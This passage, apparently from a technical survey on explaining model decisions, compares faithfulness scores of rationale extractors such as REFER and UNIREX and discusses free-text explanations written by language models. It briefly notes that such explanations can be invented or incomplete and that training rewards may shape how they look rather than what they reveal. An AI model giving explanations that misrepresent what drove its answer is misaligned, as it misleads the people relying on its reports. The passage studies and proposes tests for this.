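Each score depends mostly on whether the model was trained for it. Without human marks, agreement with people is only 0.36, and without the faithfulness losses, faithfulness drops from 0.88 to 0.72. The most useful comparison is between models that were never trained on the faithfulness scores. With human marks only, *REFER* has a faithfulness score of 0.72, while the two-encoder version of *UNIREX* has 0.48. Training on the score can't explain that gap, so sending the gradient through the selection probably helps.

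These methods suit a builder who has human-marked words and wants an extractor that agrees with people. Showing that the extractor is also faithful requires a test not used in training, such as rewriting the selected words instead of deleting them.

### Explanations that a language model writes

A large language model can also write its reasons in sentences. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that sentences, unlike a set of highlighted words, can express how facts relate to each other. For a court case, the model could write that two periods of detention together exceed the legal limit, even if the judgment mentions them ten paragraphs apart.

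The four constraints have no direct equivalent here because a written explanation has no mask. It can be short, fluent and complete while the answer depends on a paragraph it never mentions, and it can contain facts that are not in the text. The 2023 paper on DAR argued against this approach where the stakes are high because language models can invent reasoning, and added that they were poor at extracting passages. Models have improved greatly since then, so the point about extraction may no longer hold, but explanations can still be invented or incomplete whenever nothing forces the answer to depend on them.

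If the explanation cites paragraphs, a developer can still check it by removing or rewriting one of them and asking the question again. This check matters even more when training rewards the explanations themselves, because the reward can change how they look more than what they reveal about the decision.
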